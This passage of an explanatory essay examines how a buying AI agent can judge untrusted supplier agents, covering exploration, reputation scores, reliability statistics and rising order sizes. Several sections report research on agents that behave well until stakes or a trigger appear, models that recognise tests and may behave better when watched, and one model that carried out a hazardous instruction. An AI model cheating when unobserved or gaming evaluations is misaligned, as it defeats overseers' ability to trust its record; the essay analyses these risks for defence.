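The buyer also has to trust the issuer. Hood acknowledges that a compromised issuer could give any agent any score, and suggests consulting several independent issuers. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) raises a similar objection to SAGA, a scheme in which a central provider enforces the rules. It describes SAGA as strong within one organisation's domain, but dependent on a trusted party that agents on an open network may not have. Hood's June version also does not settle how an agent moves between tiers or what happens when its owner loses control of the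 domain.

### Why a verified name still helps

A cheat can register a domain as easily as an honest supplier can, so a verified name is poor evidence of honesty. It is still useful because the buyer can attach later evidence to it. If a supplier signs everything with keys from the same address, the buyer can connect last week's worthless $5 file with today's offer of a $500 one. A stable name also helps an honest supplier, since without one buyers would have to treat every order as the first. Meunier and Major designed their signatures mainly for honest operators that want sites to recognise them again. A cheat can drop its name, so a bad record deters it only if getting a new name takes money or effort.

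A name that leads to a real company also gives a victim someone to pursue. Hu and Rong would allow pseudonyms for low-stakes dealings but want agents in high-stakes ones tied to a legal entity, or to a pseudonym that still allows recourse. In the example, a supplier earns $30 from an honest $100 order and $100 from cheating. If a supplier caught cheating only has to repay the $100, it earns more on average by cheating unless the chance of having to repay is at least 70%. Adding a $200 penalty lowers that threshold to about 23%. The chance that an anonymous supplier will have to repay is close to zero.

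In practice, few firms would sue over $100, and the company behind the name may be abroad or have no money. The verified signature may also lead to the company whose platform the agent was built on, rather than to the business that took the order. Staufer and colleagues describe agents built on HubSpot's platform as joint products of HubSpot and the business that configures them, and say that neither can fully see or control the other's part. A buyer that wants recourse therefore needs to find out which of them is responsible before it pays.

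## Why is it risky to find out what a new agent is like by dealing with it?

A buyer can't be sure from identity checks, certificates and sample jobs whether a supplier will cheat when there is something to steal. To find out, the buyer has to place a real order. Such an order is an exploratory interaction, which a party enters partly to learn what the counterparty is like. It puts something at risk, unlike a trial with made-up data.

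The information can be worth far more than it costs. Suppose again that one new supplier in five is dishonest, and that every dishonest one cheats even on a $5 order. The buyer loses an average of 20 cents per $5 order but learns which suppliers are honest. It can then earn $20 on a $100 order from each honest one, an average of $16 per supplier tried.

Research on agents that learn about one another supports some exploration, but some tests do harm that the agent can't repair afterwards. Carmel and Markovitch (1997), in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, found that exploration could significantly improve the results of an agent that models its rivals' behaviour. *How to Explore your Opponent's Strategy (almost) Optimally* (1998) set out a way to decide which tests are worth making. The agent keeps several possible models of its opponent, with a probability for each. It rates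 every move by its expected long-run payoff and by how much it would reveal about the opponent. A move with a low immediate payoff can be the best choice if it helps the agent tell apart two models that call for different play.

### A test with no way back

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a simple example. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or cheat ("defect"). Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

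Suppose a partner has always cooperated so far. It may cooperate whatever happens, in which case a ruthless player could exploit it for 5 points a round. Or it may be a "grim trigger" player, which cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. The only way to tell them apart is to defect. Chakraborty and Stone (2008), in *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries*, use this pair to show that no learner can play optimally against both unless it can wipe the history and start again.

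Cooperating with grim trigger for 50 rounds earns 150 points. A player that defects in the first round gets 5 points, then at most 1 point in each of the other 49, for a total of 54 at best. Identifying its partner's strategy this way loses the player at least 96 points.

| Partner | What the player does after the test | Total over 50 rounds | Compared with 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Keeps defecting | 250 | +100 |
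| Copies the player's last move | Cooperates again | 149 | −1 |
| Punishes for ten rounds | Cooperates again | 122 | −28 |
| Grim trigger | Keeps defecting | 54 | −96 |

If the partner must be one that either always cooperates or plays grim trigger, the test gains points on average only when the chance that the partner always cooperates is above 49%. Waiting reduces both the possible loss and the possible gain. In round 40, the test would lose 18 points against grim trigger and gain 22 against a partner that always cooperates.

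An honest buyer doesn't want to exploit its suppliers, but it may want to know how they react to a late payment or a complaint. If a supplier responds by refusing all further orders, the buyer has learned how it reacts but has lost the supplier. Testing a partner by trusting it risks much less in this game, because a player that cooperates once with a partner that always defects loses a single point. A $5 order is also a low-risk test, as long as the buyer can lose only the $5. If the buyer also hands over its customer list, it can't take the list back.

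Chakraborty and Stone get around the problem by having the learner meet many opponents from the same population, so that what it learns from one helps it with the next. In their example, an auctioneer sells repeatedly to a pool of bidders. A buyer might similarly test one of ten suppliers that run on the same model and apply the lesson to the other nine. This could save a lot of money, but suppliers with the same model may have different instructions from their principals. They may also tell each other about a buyer that behaves badly.

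### What a test gives away

The counterparty learns from the test too. If a buying agent always places three $5 orders before a $100 one, a supplier that has seen the pattern knows when to start cheating. If the buyer plants errors in a sample table, the supplier learns which errors the buyer checks for. A buyer that rejects a price of $110 and accepts $100 has revealed something about its budget.

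In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2018) survey the methods that agents use to predict one another. By their definition, a model takes part of the history of an interaction and returns a prediction, such as the other agent's next action or its goal. Early methods assumed that the other agent's behaviour was fixed, because changing behaviour is harder to track. More recent methods often allow for an agent that learns, which may itself be modelling whoever is studying it. Albrecht and Stone list safe and efficient exploration among the field's open problems.

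A learner can lose out even when it learns correctly. Chakraborty and Stone describe a "bully", a player that works out which of its moves will get the most favourable response from a learner and then sticks to it. In their version of the game of chicken, each player gets 3 points if both give way and 1 if neither does. If only one gives way, it gets 2 and the other gets 4. The bully never gives way, so the learner does best by always giving way, and gets 2 points a round. In the same way, a supplier that never lowers its price could train a learning buyer to pay it.

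### Choosing among several suppliers

With several suppliers available, the buyer must decide how long to try each one before settling on one. Statisticians call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best results so far may never discover a better one, while one who keeps trying them all wastes money on the bad ones. The usual measure of failure is regret, which is how much less the gambler's choices win on average than always playing the best machine would.

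A common solution is the upper-confidence-bound rule, which gives each supplier the score

success rate so far + *c* × √(ln *t* / *n*)

and places the next order with the highest scorer. Here *t* is the number of orders placed so far, *n* is the number that went to this supplier, and *c* sets the weight on exploration. The second term is a bonus for suppliers that the buyer has rarely tried.

Suppose *c* is 1 and the buyer has placed 20 orders. Supplier A filled 10 of its 16 correctly, and supplier B filled 2 of its 4. A scores 0.625 + 0.433 = 1.06 and B scores 0.5 + 0.865 = 1.37, so the next order goes to B despite its lower success rate. B's bonus shrinks as it receives more orders, and if it keeps getting half of them wrong, A's score will overtake B's.

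*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models make this choice well by themselves. A model had to pass simple arithmetic questions to one of two simulated peers, one that was right 60% of the time and one that was right 50% of the time. In each of 50 rounds, the model saw how often it had asked each peer and how often each had been right. The instructions also warned that a peer with few attempts might be "underexplored". Choi and colleagues ran the test 30 times with each of GPT-4, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

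The models tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds, and it was often the worse one. The upper-confidence-bound rule sent most questions to the better peer and occasionally tried the other. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models in several versions of the test, but it also often settled too early.

With success rates this close, the mistake does little harm and is hard to avoid. Always asking the worse peer yields 25 correct answers on average instead of 30, and even after 25 questions to each peer, the worse one would have at least as many correct answers more than a quarter of the time. More worryingly, in another version of the test, Qwen frequently gave nearly every question to a peer with a success rate of 0.1 when the other's was 0.5, although a few tries of each would usually have shown which was better.

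Choi and colleagues then tried to help Qwen choose between peers with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4. Without help, it favoured the worse peer over the last ten rounds in half the runs. Putting the formula in its instructions reduced this to 23% of runs. When a separate program calculated the scores and Qwen only had to read them, it never favoured the worse peer. A firm could similarly have ordinary software score its suppliers, though a stronger model might manage the arithmetic alone.

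Choi and colleagues' method, MACE, goes further by letting an algorithm make the choice. It extends the upper-confidence-bound rule to account for details of the situation, such as how much a peer's latest answer differs from the agent's own and from everyone else's. Even a peer that the agent knows well can therefore get a bonus in an unfamiliar kind of situation.

The researchers tested MACE in groups of agents that consulted one another and then revised their answers. In one group, ten copies of Qwen each held a different part of the evidence. Agents that chose their own peers had more regret than agents that chose at random, and MACE had less than either. Its advantage lasted after the researchers stopped it from learning. In a group of four different models answering graduate-level questions, GPT-5 consulted the much weaker Qwen in 294 of 297 interactions when it chose for itself. MACE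 spread its choices more evenly.

Choi and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, MACE's average regret per round shrinks towards zero. In a case they construct, an agent that always picks the peer that has done best so far keeps adding regret at a steady average rate, because an unlucky start can make it avoid the better peer permanently.

However, MACE had information that a buyer would usually lack. It learned from scores that compared each answer with the correct one, and it received a summary of every agent's previous answers before choosing which ones to consult. A buyer may not discover the errors in a dataset until much later, and it can't see the work of suppliers it hasn't paid.

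### Suppliers that want the next order

The peers in these tests had nothing to gain from winning the agent's business, but an opportunist may fill small orders honestly to get a large one. If every dishonest supplier does this, the $5 test is useless. The $100 order that follows breaks even only if at least one in five dishonest suppliers reveal their dishonesty on the small order.

A buyer that assumes every supplier is either honest or always cheats will grow more confident that an opportunist is honest after each good delivery. Albrecht and Stone warn that this kind of updating generally can't reveal whether a model is correct. It shows which candidate fits best, but all of them may be wrong. Their own method in *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (2017) assumes that the true type is among those the agent considers.

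A cheat can also exploit the bonus for untested suppliers. Suppose one supplier has filled 90 of a buyer's 100 orders correctly, and then a newcomer appears that cheats every time. With *c* at 1, the upper-confidence-bound rule sends the newcomer four orders in a row before going back to the established supplier. At $100 each, the buyer loses $400, and it may lose another $400 if the cheat returns under a new name. Halving *c* cuts the four orders to two, but also makes the buyer slower to give a good newcomer a second chance after an honest mistake.

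Chakraborty and Stone's learner is even more optimistic about the unknown. The version for predictable opponents assumes that in any situation it hasn't yet seen, the opponent will do whatever suits the learner best. That encourages it to explore, which is useful when a bad surprise means losing a few points. Loftin, Saha and Hofmann, in *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that optimistic exploration can also waste the learner's time in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

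An agent that settles too early has the opposite weakness, because a cheat can win its loyalty with a few good deliveries at the start. A buyer can limit both problems by deciding whom to try separately from how much to risk. It can then be optimistic about trying newcomers while strictly limiting what it risks on them. If every order to a newcomer is for $5, four failures in a row cost $20.

### Gambling only with winnings

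Work on games such as poker offers a stricter way to limit the risk. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player a minimum average result whatever the opponent does. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* explains that this strategy tends to be too cautious against a weak opponent because it doesn't actively exploit the opponent's mistakes. But a player that relies on an estimate of how the opponent plays has no such guarantee if the estimate is wrong.

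*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) proposes risking only what earlier rounds have won. Suppose a careful player can guarantee a score of 0, and the opponent's mistakes have put it 6 points ahead. It can now try a strategy that might lose up to 6 points, because even if it has misjudged the opponent, it will end with at least 0. Lucky wins shouldn't count towards the 6 points, since even a perfect opponent can lose a hand of poker through bad luck.

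A later paper, *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), adapts the idea for players that know only an approximate equilibrium, because exact ones can be very hard to compute. Its methods guarantee that the player does no worse than its starting strategy would in the worst case.

The rule also protects against deception. In *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) consider vulnerability to deception a common weakness of methods for exploiting opponents. An opponent can play badly at first to lure the player into a gamble, but in a zero-sum game its early losses go to the player, so under the rule it can at best win back what it lost.

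In trade, a supplier that plans to cheat can profit while it wins the buyer's confidence, earning $30 on each $100 order it delivers honestly. The buyer also profits from those orders, so a limit based on the buyer's past gains still protects it from an overall loss. But the limit doesn't discourage the supplier from cheating later, as it would if the supplier lost money on every honest delivery.

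If applied strictly, the rule would also prevent trade from starting. A buyer that hasn't won anything yet isn't allowed to risk anything, so it never places a first order. The same happens in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player can guarantee itself 1 point a round by always defecting. Cooperating puts that point at risk, so two players that refuse to fall behind the guarantee at any time will defect for all 50 rounds and finish with 50 points each. If both were willing to fall one point behind, they could cooperate from the start and get 150 points each.

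A buyer therefore needs some money that it is prepared to lose. Damer and Gini, at the University of Minnesota, propose a method for games that aren't zero-sum. The player sets a safety margin based on how much risk it will tolerate. It then balances the best response to its prediction of the opponent against a guaranteed worst case, taking into account how confident it is in the prediction.

With a starting budget of $5 and a 20% profit on each honest order, a buyer that always risked its whole balance would need 17 good deliveries before it could afford a $100 order. If the supplier then cheated, the buyer would lose its accumulated profit and at most $5 of its original money. If the supplier was honest all along, the buyer would have missed out on a lot of profit by starting small.

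The calculation works only if the buyer knows the most it can lose. In poker, the rules fix that amount, but a supplier's file might cause $400 of further damage. At a profit of $1 on each $5 order, the buyer would need 400 good deliveries to cover that damage.

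## How much does a clean track record prove?

A buyer that starts with small orders soon has a track record to judge the supplier by. If the supplier makes mistakes at a steady rate, the buyer can use the record to estimate that rate and the uncertainty in the estimate. But if the supplier chooses when to cheat, the same calculation can be badly wrong, however long the record is.

### Turning a record into a score

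In *The Beta Reputation System* (2002), Jøsang and Ismail propose a simple way to score a trader. The buyer counts the good results, *r*, and the bad results, *s*. The estimated chance that the next result will be good is

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

A supplier with no record scores 0.5, and a supplier with seven good results and one bad result scores 8/10, or 0.8. The formula gives the average of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is. It assumes every rate was equally plausible before the first trade.

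The curve narrows as results accumulate, but you can't see this from the score alone. A supplier with three good results and no bad ones scores 0.8, and so does one with 79 good and 19 bad. The middle 95% of the curve runs from about 0.40 to 0.99 for the first supplier and from about 0.72 to 0.87 for the second.

In the dataset example, a $100 order breaks even when the chance of failure is one in six. Under the beta model, a new supplier's estimated chance of failure falls to one in six after four good deliveries and one in seven after a fifth. But the model starts every newcomer at an even chance of failing, which is too pessimistic for a market where four suppliers in five are honest. A buyer that knows this could start the count at four good results and one bad, instead of one of each.

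Jøsang and Ismail also let a buyer add other buyers' counts to its own, giving less weight to reports from buyers with poor reputations. They suggest giving larger deals more weight, so that trivial ones don't dominate the score. If a $100 order counts as one result and a $5 order as a twentieth of one, twenty good $5 deliveries give a score of 0.67, compared with 0.95 when every order counts equally.

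A long record makes the score slow to change. After 200 good deliveries, a supplier could steal 40 payments in a row before its estimated failure rate passed one in six. Software that follows only the score would keep buying after the first theft, when any sensible buyer would stop.

Jøsang and Ismail address this with a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks all the earlier counts whenever a new result arrives. With a factor of 0.9, one theft after those 200 deliveries raises the estimate to one in six, and a second raises it to almost one in four. But with this factor the counts never add up to more than about ten trades, so even an endless clean record can't bring the estimate below one in twelve.

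In *DynaTrust*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) keep the whole record but count bad conduct much more heavily than good. They aim to catch agents that behave well for a long time and then turn harmful when a trigger appears. They report success rates above 86% in tests on teams of coding agents. However, their system also screens suspicious instructions before another agent acts on them, so the trust score may account for only part of that success. The system also starts every agent at full trust, which may suit a firm's own agents but would be dangerous with unfamiliar ones.

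### The rule of three

Suppose a supplier has filled 30 orders without a failure. If its true failure rate were 2%, it would have a better than even chance of doing this. If the rate were 10%, the chance would be only about 4%. Statisticians often rule out a rate when it would produce the observed record less than 5% of the time. By that standard, 30 orders without a failure rule out failure rates above about 10%, but not lower rates.

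If orders are independent and the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean orders in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, hence the name "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had completed more than 30 operations without a particular complication. For shorter records, the buyer can solve the equation exactly, which shows that five clean trades are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

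The number of clean trades a buyer needs depends on how much a failure would cost. The table uses break-even points from the dataset example.

| Order | Break-even failure rate | Clean trades needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 6 | 17 |
| $100, with $400 of further damage | 1 in 26 | 77 |
| $5, with $400 of further damage | 1 in 406 | 1,215 |

Seventeen trades is far more than the four required to reach the same break-even point under the beta model. The beta model estimates the average failure rate, while the rule of three gives the highest rate the record hasn't ruled out. After 30 clean trades, the beta model gives about a 3% chance that the next trade fails, but only a 51% chance that the next 30 all succeed.

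For an ordinary purchase, the average is usually a better guide than the upper limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using an upper limit out of caution can backfire when the figure is used in a later decision, and recommends using all the available information instead. A buyer that treated every supplier with five clean trades as 45% likely to fail would turn away many good ones. The upper limit is more useful when a single failure could do damage the buyer couldn't recover from.

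### When failures must be very rare

A firm might want to let a supplier's agent write directly to its live database, where one failure in a thousand could cost more than the arrangement is worth. Engineers have a similar problem when they assess the protection systems of nuclear power plants. When failures must be this rare, the assessor's conclusion about reliability depends heavily on what they believed before seeing the track record.

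Conservative Bayesian inference avoids relying on beliefs that the assessor can't justify. The assessor states only a few beliefs that have evidence behind them, such as an 80% chance that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. Many starting distributions fit those beliefs. The assessor updates all of them on the track record and uses the one that gives the worst result.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much the required track record depends on the assessor's starting assumptions. Suppose an assessor wants to be 99% sure that some software will handle its next 46 tasks without failing. The assessor needs 4,602 clean runs under the beta model's assumption that every failure rate is equally plausible. The conservative version keeps only two probabilities from that assumption, that the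 failure rate is below one in a million and that it is between one in a million and one in 10,000, and requires 46,861 clean runs. If the assessor specifies too little at the start, a single failure reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, and no number of later successes can raise it.

Even these figures assume that the runs are independent. Twenty orders to clean near-identical tables may provide little more evidence than one, because a supplier that can handle the first can probably handle the rest. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when results may be correlated and other evidence is weak, a longer clean run can even lower a cautious assessor's confidence. The assessor can't rule out that the software is slightly too unreliable and that its successes come in long streaks.

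Few buyers will ever place 46,861 orders with one supplier. For the database, the firm would do better to limit the damage a failure can cause, for example by having the supplier work on a copy.

### When the supplier chooses its moment

Engineers who test a reactor's protection system don't expect it to behave well only until somebody relies on it, but an AI agent might do that. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates reliability, which is how well a service performs under stated conditions, from security, which concerns threats such as deliberate attacks. He argues that evidence of reliability can't replace a security argument. A buyer makes that substitution when it uses reliability statistics to judge an agent that might cheat.

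Suppose again that one new supplier in five is dishonest, and that honest suppliers always deliver. If dishonest suppliers cheat on half of all trades at random, only one in 32 will get through five trades without cheating. The chance that a supplier with five clean trades is dishonest is then

(0.2 × 1/32) / (0.2 × 1/32 + 0.8) ≈ 0.8%.

Now suppose that dishonest suppliers behave well whenever little is at stake, and that all five orders were for $5. Every supplier passes, honest or not, so the chance of dishonesty stays at 20%. The buyer sees the same five clean deliveries in both cases. A $100 order placed next makes almost $20 on average in the first case, but loses $4 on average in the second if dishonest suppliers think $100 is worth stealing.

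A real market may contain both kinds of cheat. The last column of the table below assumes equal numbers of each.

| Clean $5 trades | Dishonest suppliers cheat at random | Dishonest suppliers wait for a larger order | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 20% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 20% | 11.4% |
| 30 | Almost 0 | 20% | 11.1% |

In the mixed market, the first few trades expose most of the careless cheats. After that, the buyer learns almost nothing from further clean $5 trades, since nearly all the remaining cheats are patient. A clean trade is evidence of honesty only to the extent that a dishonest supplier would have been less likely than an honest one to deliver it.

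A more cautious formula can't solve this problem for the buyer either. The beta model, the rule of three and conservative Bayesian inference all start from the same counts, which in this example are identical for an honest supplier and a patient cheat.

Traders have used good records to attempt fraud. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly by rating each other and partly through honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before paying, and the sale fell through.

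### XZ Utils

The best documented case of someone patiently earning trust and then abusing it involves people rather than AI agents. XZ Utils is free software for compressing data, and most Linux systems include it. For years, a volunteer named Lasse Collin maintained it largely alone. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful changes. In 2022, several other accounts complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to share control. These accounts had little other history, and many observers believe they were part of the plot.

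Jia Tan gradually took on more of the work and by the spring of 2023 was publishing official releases. In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version with a hidden back door, which could have let the attacker take control of many of the computers that installed it. A Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, found the back door a few weeks later while investigating why some logins took about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux, so the damage was limited.

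Jia Tan's record was largely genuine. The earlier contributions helped the project, and a score based on counting good and bad ones would have been excellent just before the attack. Freund found the back door by investigating a fault in the software's behavior, without relying on Jia Tan's reputation.

It is unclear from this case how common such patience is, because an attacker who is still waiting looks like any other good contributor. But someone was willing to do more than two years of useful work to prepare for an attack. A supplier agent might need far less patience, since it could fill hundreds of small orders in a day and make a profit on each.

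Collin had also extended trust from one activity to another. Suggesting a change that someone else can review is much less risky than publishing a release that computers around the world will install.

### From one kind of order to another

A buyer can reduce this problem by sorting the record by how much was at stake. Suppose a supplier has made 200 good deliveries, of which 190 were for $5, nine for $50 and one for $500. If the buyer is considering another $500 order, only one past delivery is closely comparable. At the 95% confidence level used in the rule of three, one good delivery rules out only failure rates above 95%.

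That one trade may still be the most informative item in the record. If every opportunist in the market would cheat at $500, one honest $500 delivery would show that the supplier isn't one of them, which no number of $5 deliveries could do. But some opportunists may deliver honestly at $500 because they are waiting for a $5,000 order.

The buyer should sort orders by how much it could lose rather than by price. A $5 order that gives the supplier access to the firm's customer list belongs with the large orders.

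Even an honest supplier's track record also depends on the kind of work it was given. Zhao describes an evaluation in which GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a buyer's jobs resembled the first test, the buyer would get about 87% correct answers, while a buyer with the opposite mix would get about 59%. Zhao also cites Sclar and colleagues, who found that changing the format of a request without changing its meaning could shift one small model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Another buyer's reference is therefore weak evidence unless that buyer's jobs were similar to one's own.

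Zhao concludes that a claim about reliability should specify the user, the kind of work, the version of the service and what counts as a failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that records that don't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. Similarly, a buyer that notes only "two bad deliveries" can't tell later whether they were late deliveries or thefts.

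An old record can still provide some evidence of safety in a new setting. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a driverless car with a clean winter record that will now drive in the same city in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous for the car. Using conservative Bayesian inference, they calculate that 1,000 clean winter runs can replace only about 120 summer ones. Further winter runs add less and less, because the result comes to depend on the assessor's initial judgements.

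This small credit rests on the belief that the new setting is probably no worse than the old one. A buyer moving from $5 orders to $500 orders has reason to think the new setting is worse, because a larger order makes cheating more tempting. The method therefore gives the buyer little basis for applying a seller's record of honesty on small orders to large ones. The buyer might reasonably carry over evidence of the seller's skill, if the larger job is just a longer table of the same kind.

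### Is it still the same agent?

The driverless-car calculation also assumes that the car's software stays the same. But a supplier's agent may change between orders, and Zhao treats any change as a reason to ask whether the old evidence still applies. Discarding the whole record after every minor update would waste useful evidence, but ignoring updates would let a dishonest or careless supplier benefit from a better agent's record.

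A supplier may also say it has fixed the cause of a failure and ask to restart with a clean record. Salako and Muhammad cite an older result by Littlewood and Wright, who showed that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume the repair made no difference. Under the beta model, supporting the claim about the next 46 tasks takes 4,602 clean runs, but one failure raises the total to 9,229.

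One way to avoid both extremes is to examine what changed. Many agents have "skill files", plain-text instructions for particular jobs that people or the agents themselves can edit. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (Leshin, Shah and Timmis, 2026) tested whether software could detect an edit that makes an agent more likely to seek out sensitive data, such as passwords.

They took 63 public skill files and wrote altered versions that clearly encouraged or discouraged such behaviour, which gave them 68 pairs. A language model turned each file into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then fitted a formula that uses the difference between the two lists to predict whether the edit encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The formula was right for 91.2% of the pairs, and all six of its mistakes had scores close to zero. Keyword rules were right for 63.2%,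 and GPT-5.4, which read the edits directly, was right for all of them.

In the full scheme, the supplier turns its files into numbers on its own machine, and a trusted third party calculates the score. The buyer learns whether an update looks risky without seeing the files.

The evidence is narrow. Leshin and colleagues tested one trait, using edits they had written to change it, so we can infer little from the results about false alarms on routine updates, which make up most real changes. They also scored the text of the files and did not observe what agents did after an edit. Most importantly for a buyer, they designed the scheme for parties that already cooperate. It may help an honest supplier prove that an update was minor, but it offers little protection against a dishonest one, who could submit harmless files while running others.

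### Can an agent tell a trial from a real order?

An agent can also behave differently without any change to its parts, if its model recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

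Li and colleagues asked the models directly and chose the questions that worked best for each one, so they measured how well the models can spot a test when asked. A model with that ability may not think about whether it is being tested while cleaning a data table, or may notice and carry on as usual.

Findings are mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which removing a model's reasoning about being tested could increase its covert actions, which suggests that the model had behaved better because it expected a test. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed such reasoning in models with publicly available weights and found at most small effects on the models' answers.

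*SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, shows how hard it is to tell whether a model behaves better because it suspects a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of runs where its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of other runs. The gap may partly reflect the tasks, since an obviously dangerous request could prompt both suspicion and a refusal. The researchers did not find that such suspicion systematically affected outcomes. In one run, the model wrote that it was in a simulated test where refusing might be correct, but still carried out the hazardous instruction.

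More realistic tests seem to help. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. Models treated these conversations as tests about as rarely as they did ordinary traffic. The researchers used the replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulated tools differed from the real ones.

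A buyer could apply the same idea by sending new suppliers an old table from its own files, with the confidential entries replaced, instead of an invented one. A small real order is better still, since the supplier's agent has no pretence to detect. But the buyer can't hide the order's price. If a dishonest principal has told its agent to deliver on orders below $300 and cheat on larger ones, the agent can do that without recognising a test.

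## How fast should the stakes rise?

A cheat that waits for a large order must first deliver small ones honestly, which is work it could have skipped. The prospect of a large theft makes that work worthwhile if orders grow quickly, but if they grow slowly, an impatient cheat does better to steal a small order now. The buyer chooses the order sizes, so it has some control over when a cheat steals and how much it takes.

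### When waiting pays

In the dataset example, a supplier earns 0.3*s* by filling an order of *s* honestly and gets *s* by cheating, so the honest margin, *m*, is 0.3. Suppose the buyer notices any theft before it orders again and then drops the supplier for good, and the supplier values a dollar from the next trade at a fraction *d* of a dollar from this one. When trades are minutes apart, *d* depends mostly on how likely the supplier thinks another order is, and little on interest rates. If the supplier sees a 60% chance of another order, *d* is 0.6.

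If each order is *g* times the size of the last, cheating now brings *s*. Delivering now and cheating on the next order brings *ms* + *dgs*. The supplier therefore does better to cheat now when

*g* < (1 − *m*) / *d*.

With *m* at 0.3 and *d* at 0.6, the limit is about 1.17. If the first order is for $10 and orders grow by 16%, cheating at once brings the supplier $10. Delivering the first order and stealing the second brings $3 now plus $11.60 later, which is worth $6.96 today, for a total of $9.96. The same comparison holds at every later order, so each further delay leaves the supplier slightly worse off, and it steals the first $10.

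If orders double instead, a supplier that delivers the first order earns $3 and can then steal $20, which is worth $12 today. The supplier prefers that total of $15 to stealing $10 immediately, and it will keep waiting as long as orders keep doubling. If the buyer caps its orders at $1,000, the supplier steals the first $1,000 order.

Slower growth catches more patient cheats, but it takes much longer to reach the top.

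| Growth per order | Steps from $10 to $1,000 | Supplier cheats on the first order if *d* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 0.667 |
| 16% | About 31 | 0.603 |
| 50% | 12 | 0.467 |
| 100% (doubling) | 7 | 0.350 |

### Honesty at the top

Once orders level off, a supplier gains nothing by waiting for a bigger one. If neither side knows when the trading will end, honest delivery is worth *ms* now, *dms* from the next order and so on, which adds up to *ms*/(1 − *d*). That is at least as much as a theft of *s* when

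*m* ≥ 1 − *d*.

With a margin of 0.3, the supplier needs a *d* of at least 0.7. At $1,000 an order, an unscrupulous supplier with a *d* of 0.8 values its future honest trade at $1,500, so it will deliver. One with a *d* of 0.6 values the same trade at $750, so it will steal.

A supplier with a *d* of 0.65 is harder to expose early because it is too impatient to stay honest at $1,000 but patient enough to wait through growth of 16%. Growth of 5% would expose it on the first order. But the closer a cheat's *d* is to 0.7, the closer the growth limit gets to zero, so no schedule of rising stakes exposes every possible cheat on the first order.

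The buyer could also pay more. If it pays $117 for work that costs the supplier $70, the supplier's margin is 40%, just enough to keep a supplier with a *d* of 0.6 honest. But the data are worth $120 to the buyer, so its profit falls from $20 to $3.

All of this depends on the buyer noticing thefts quickly. If it places one more order before it discovers the first theft, the supplier can steal twice, and the *d* needed for honesty on the plateau rises from 0.7 to about 0.84. A supplier that cheats also loses less when the buyer drops it if it can come back under a new name. The supplier also needs some idea of the schedule. It may wait to steal until after orders have stopped growing if it wrongly expects them to keep growing, or steal early if it expects them to stop.

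### Cooperation between pessimists

The economist Joel Watson developed a general theory of such relationships. In *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), two partners who don't know each other's incentives jointly set the stakes over time, and each decides whether to cooperate or betray the other. Two "good" partners could cooperate indefinitely if they were sure of each other, but a "bad" one will betray its partner sooner or later. Watson's follow-up, *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), shows that good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at first, if the stakes start small enough and grow.

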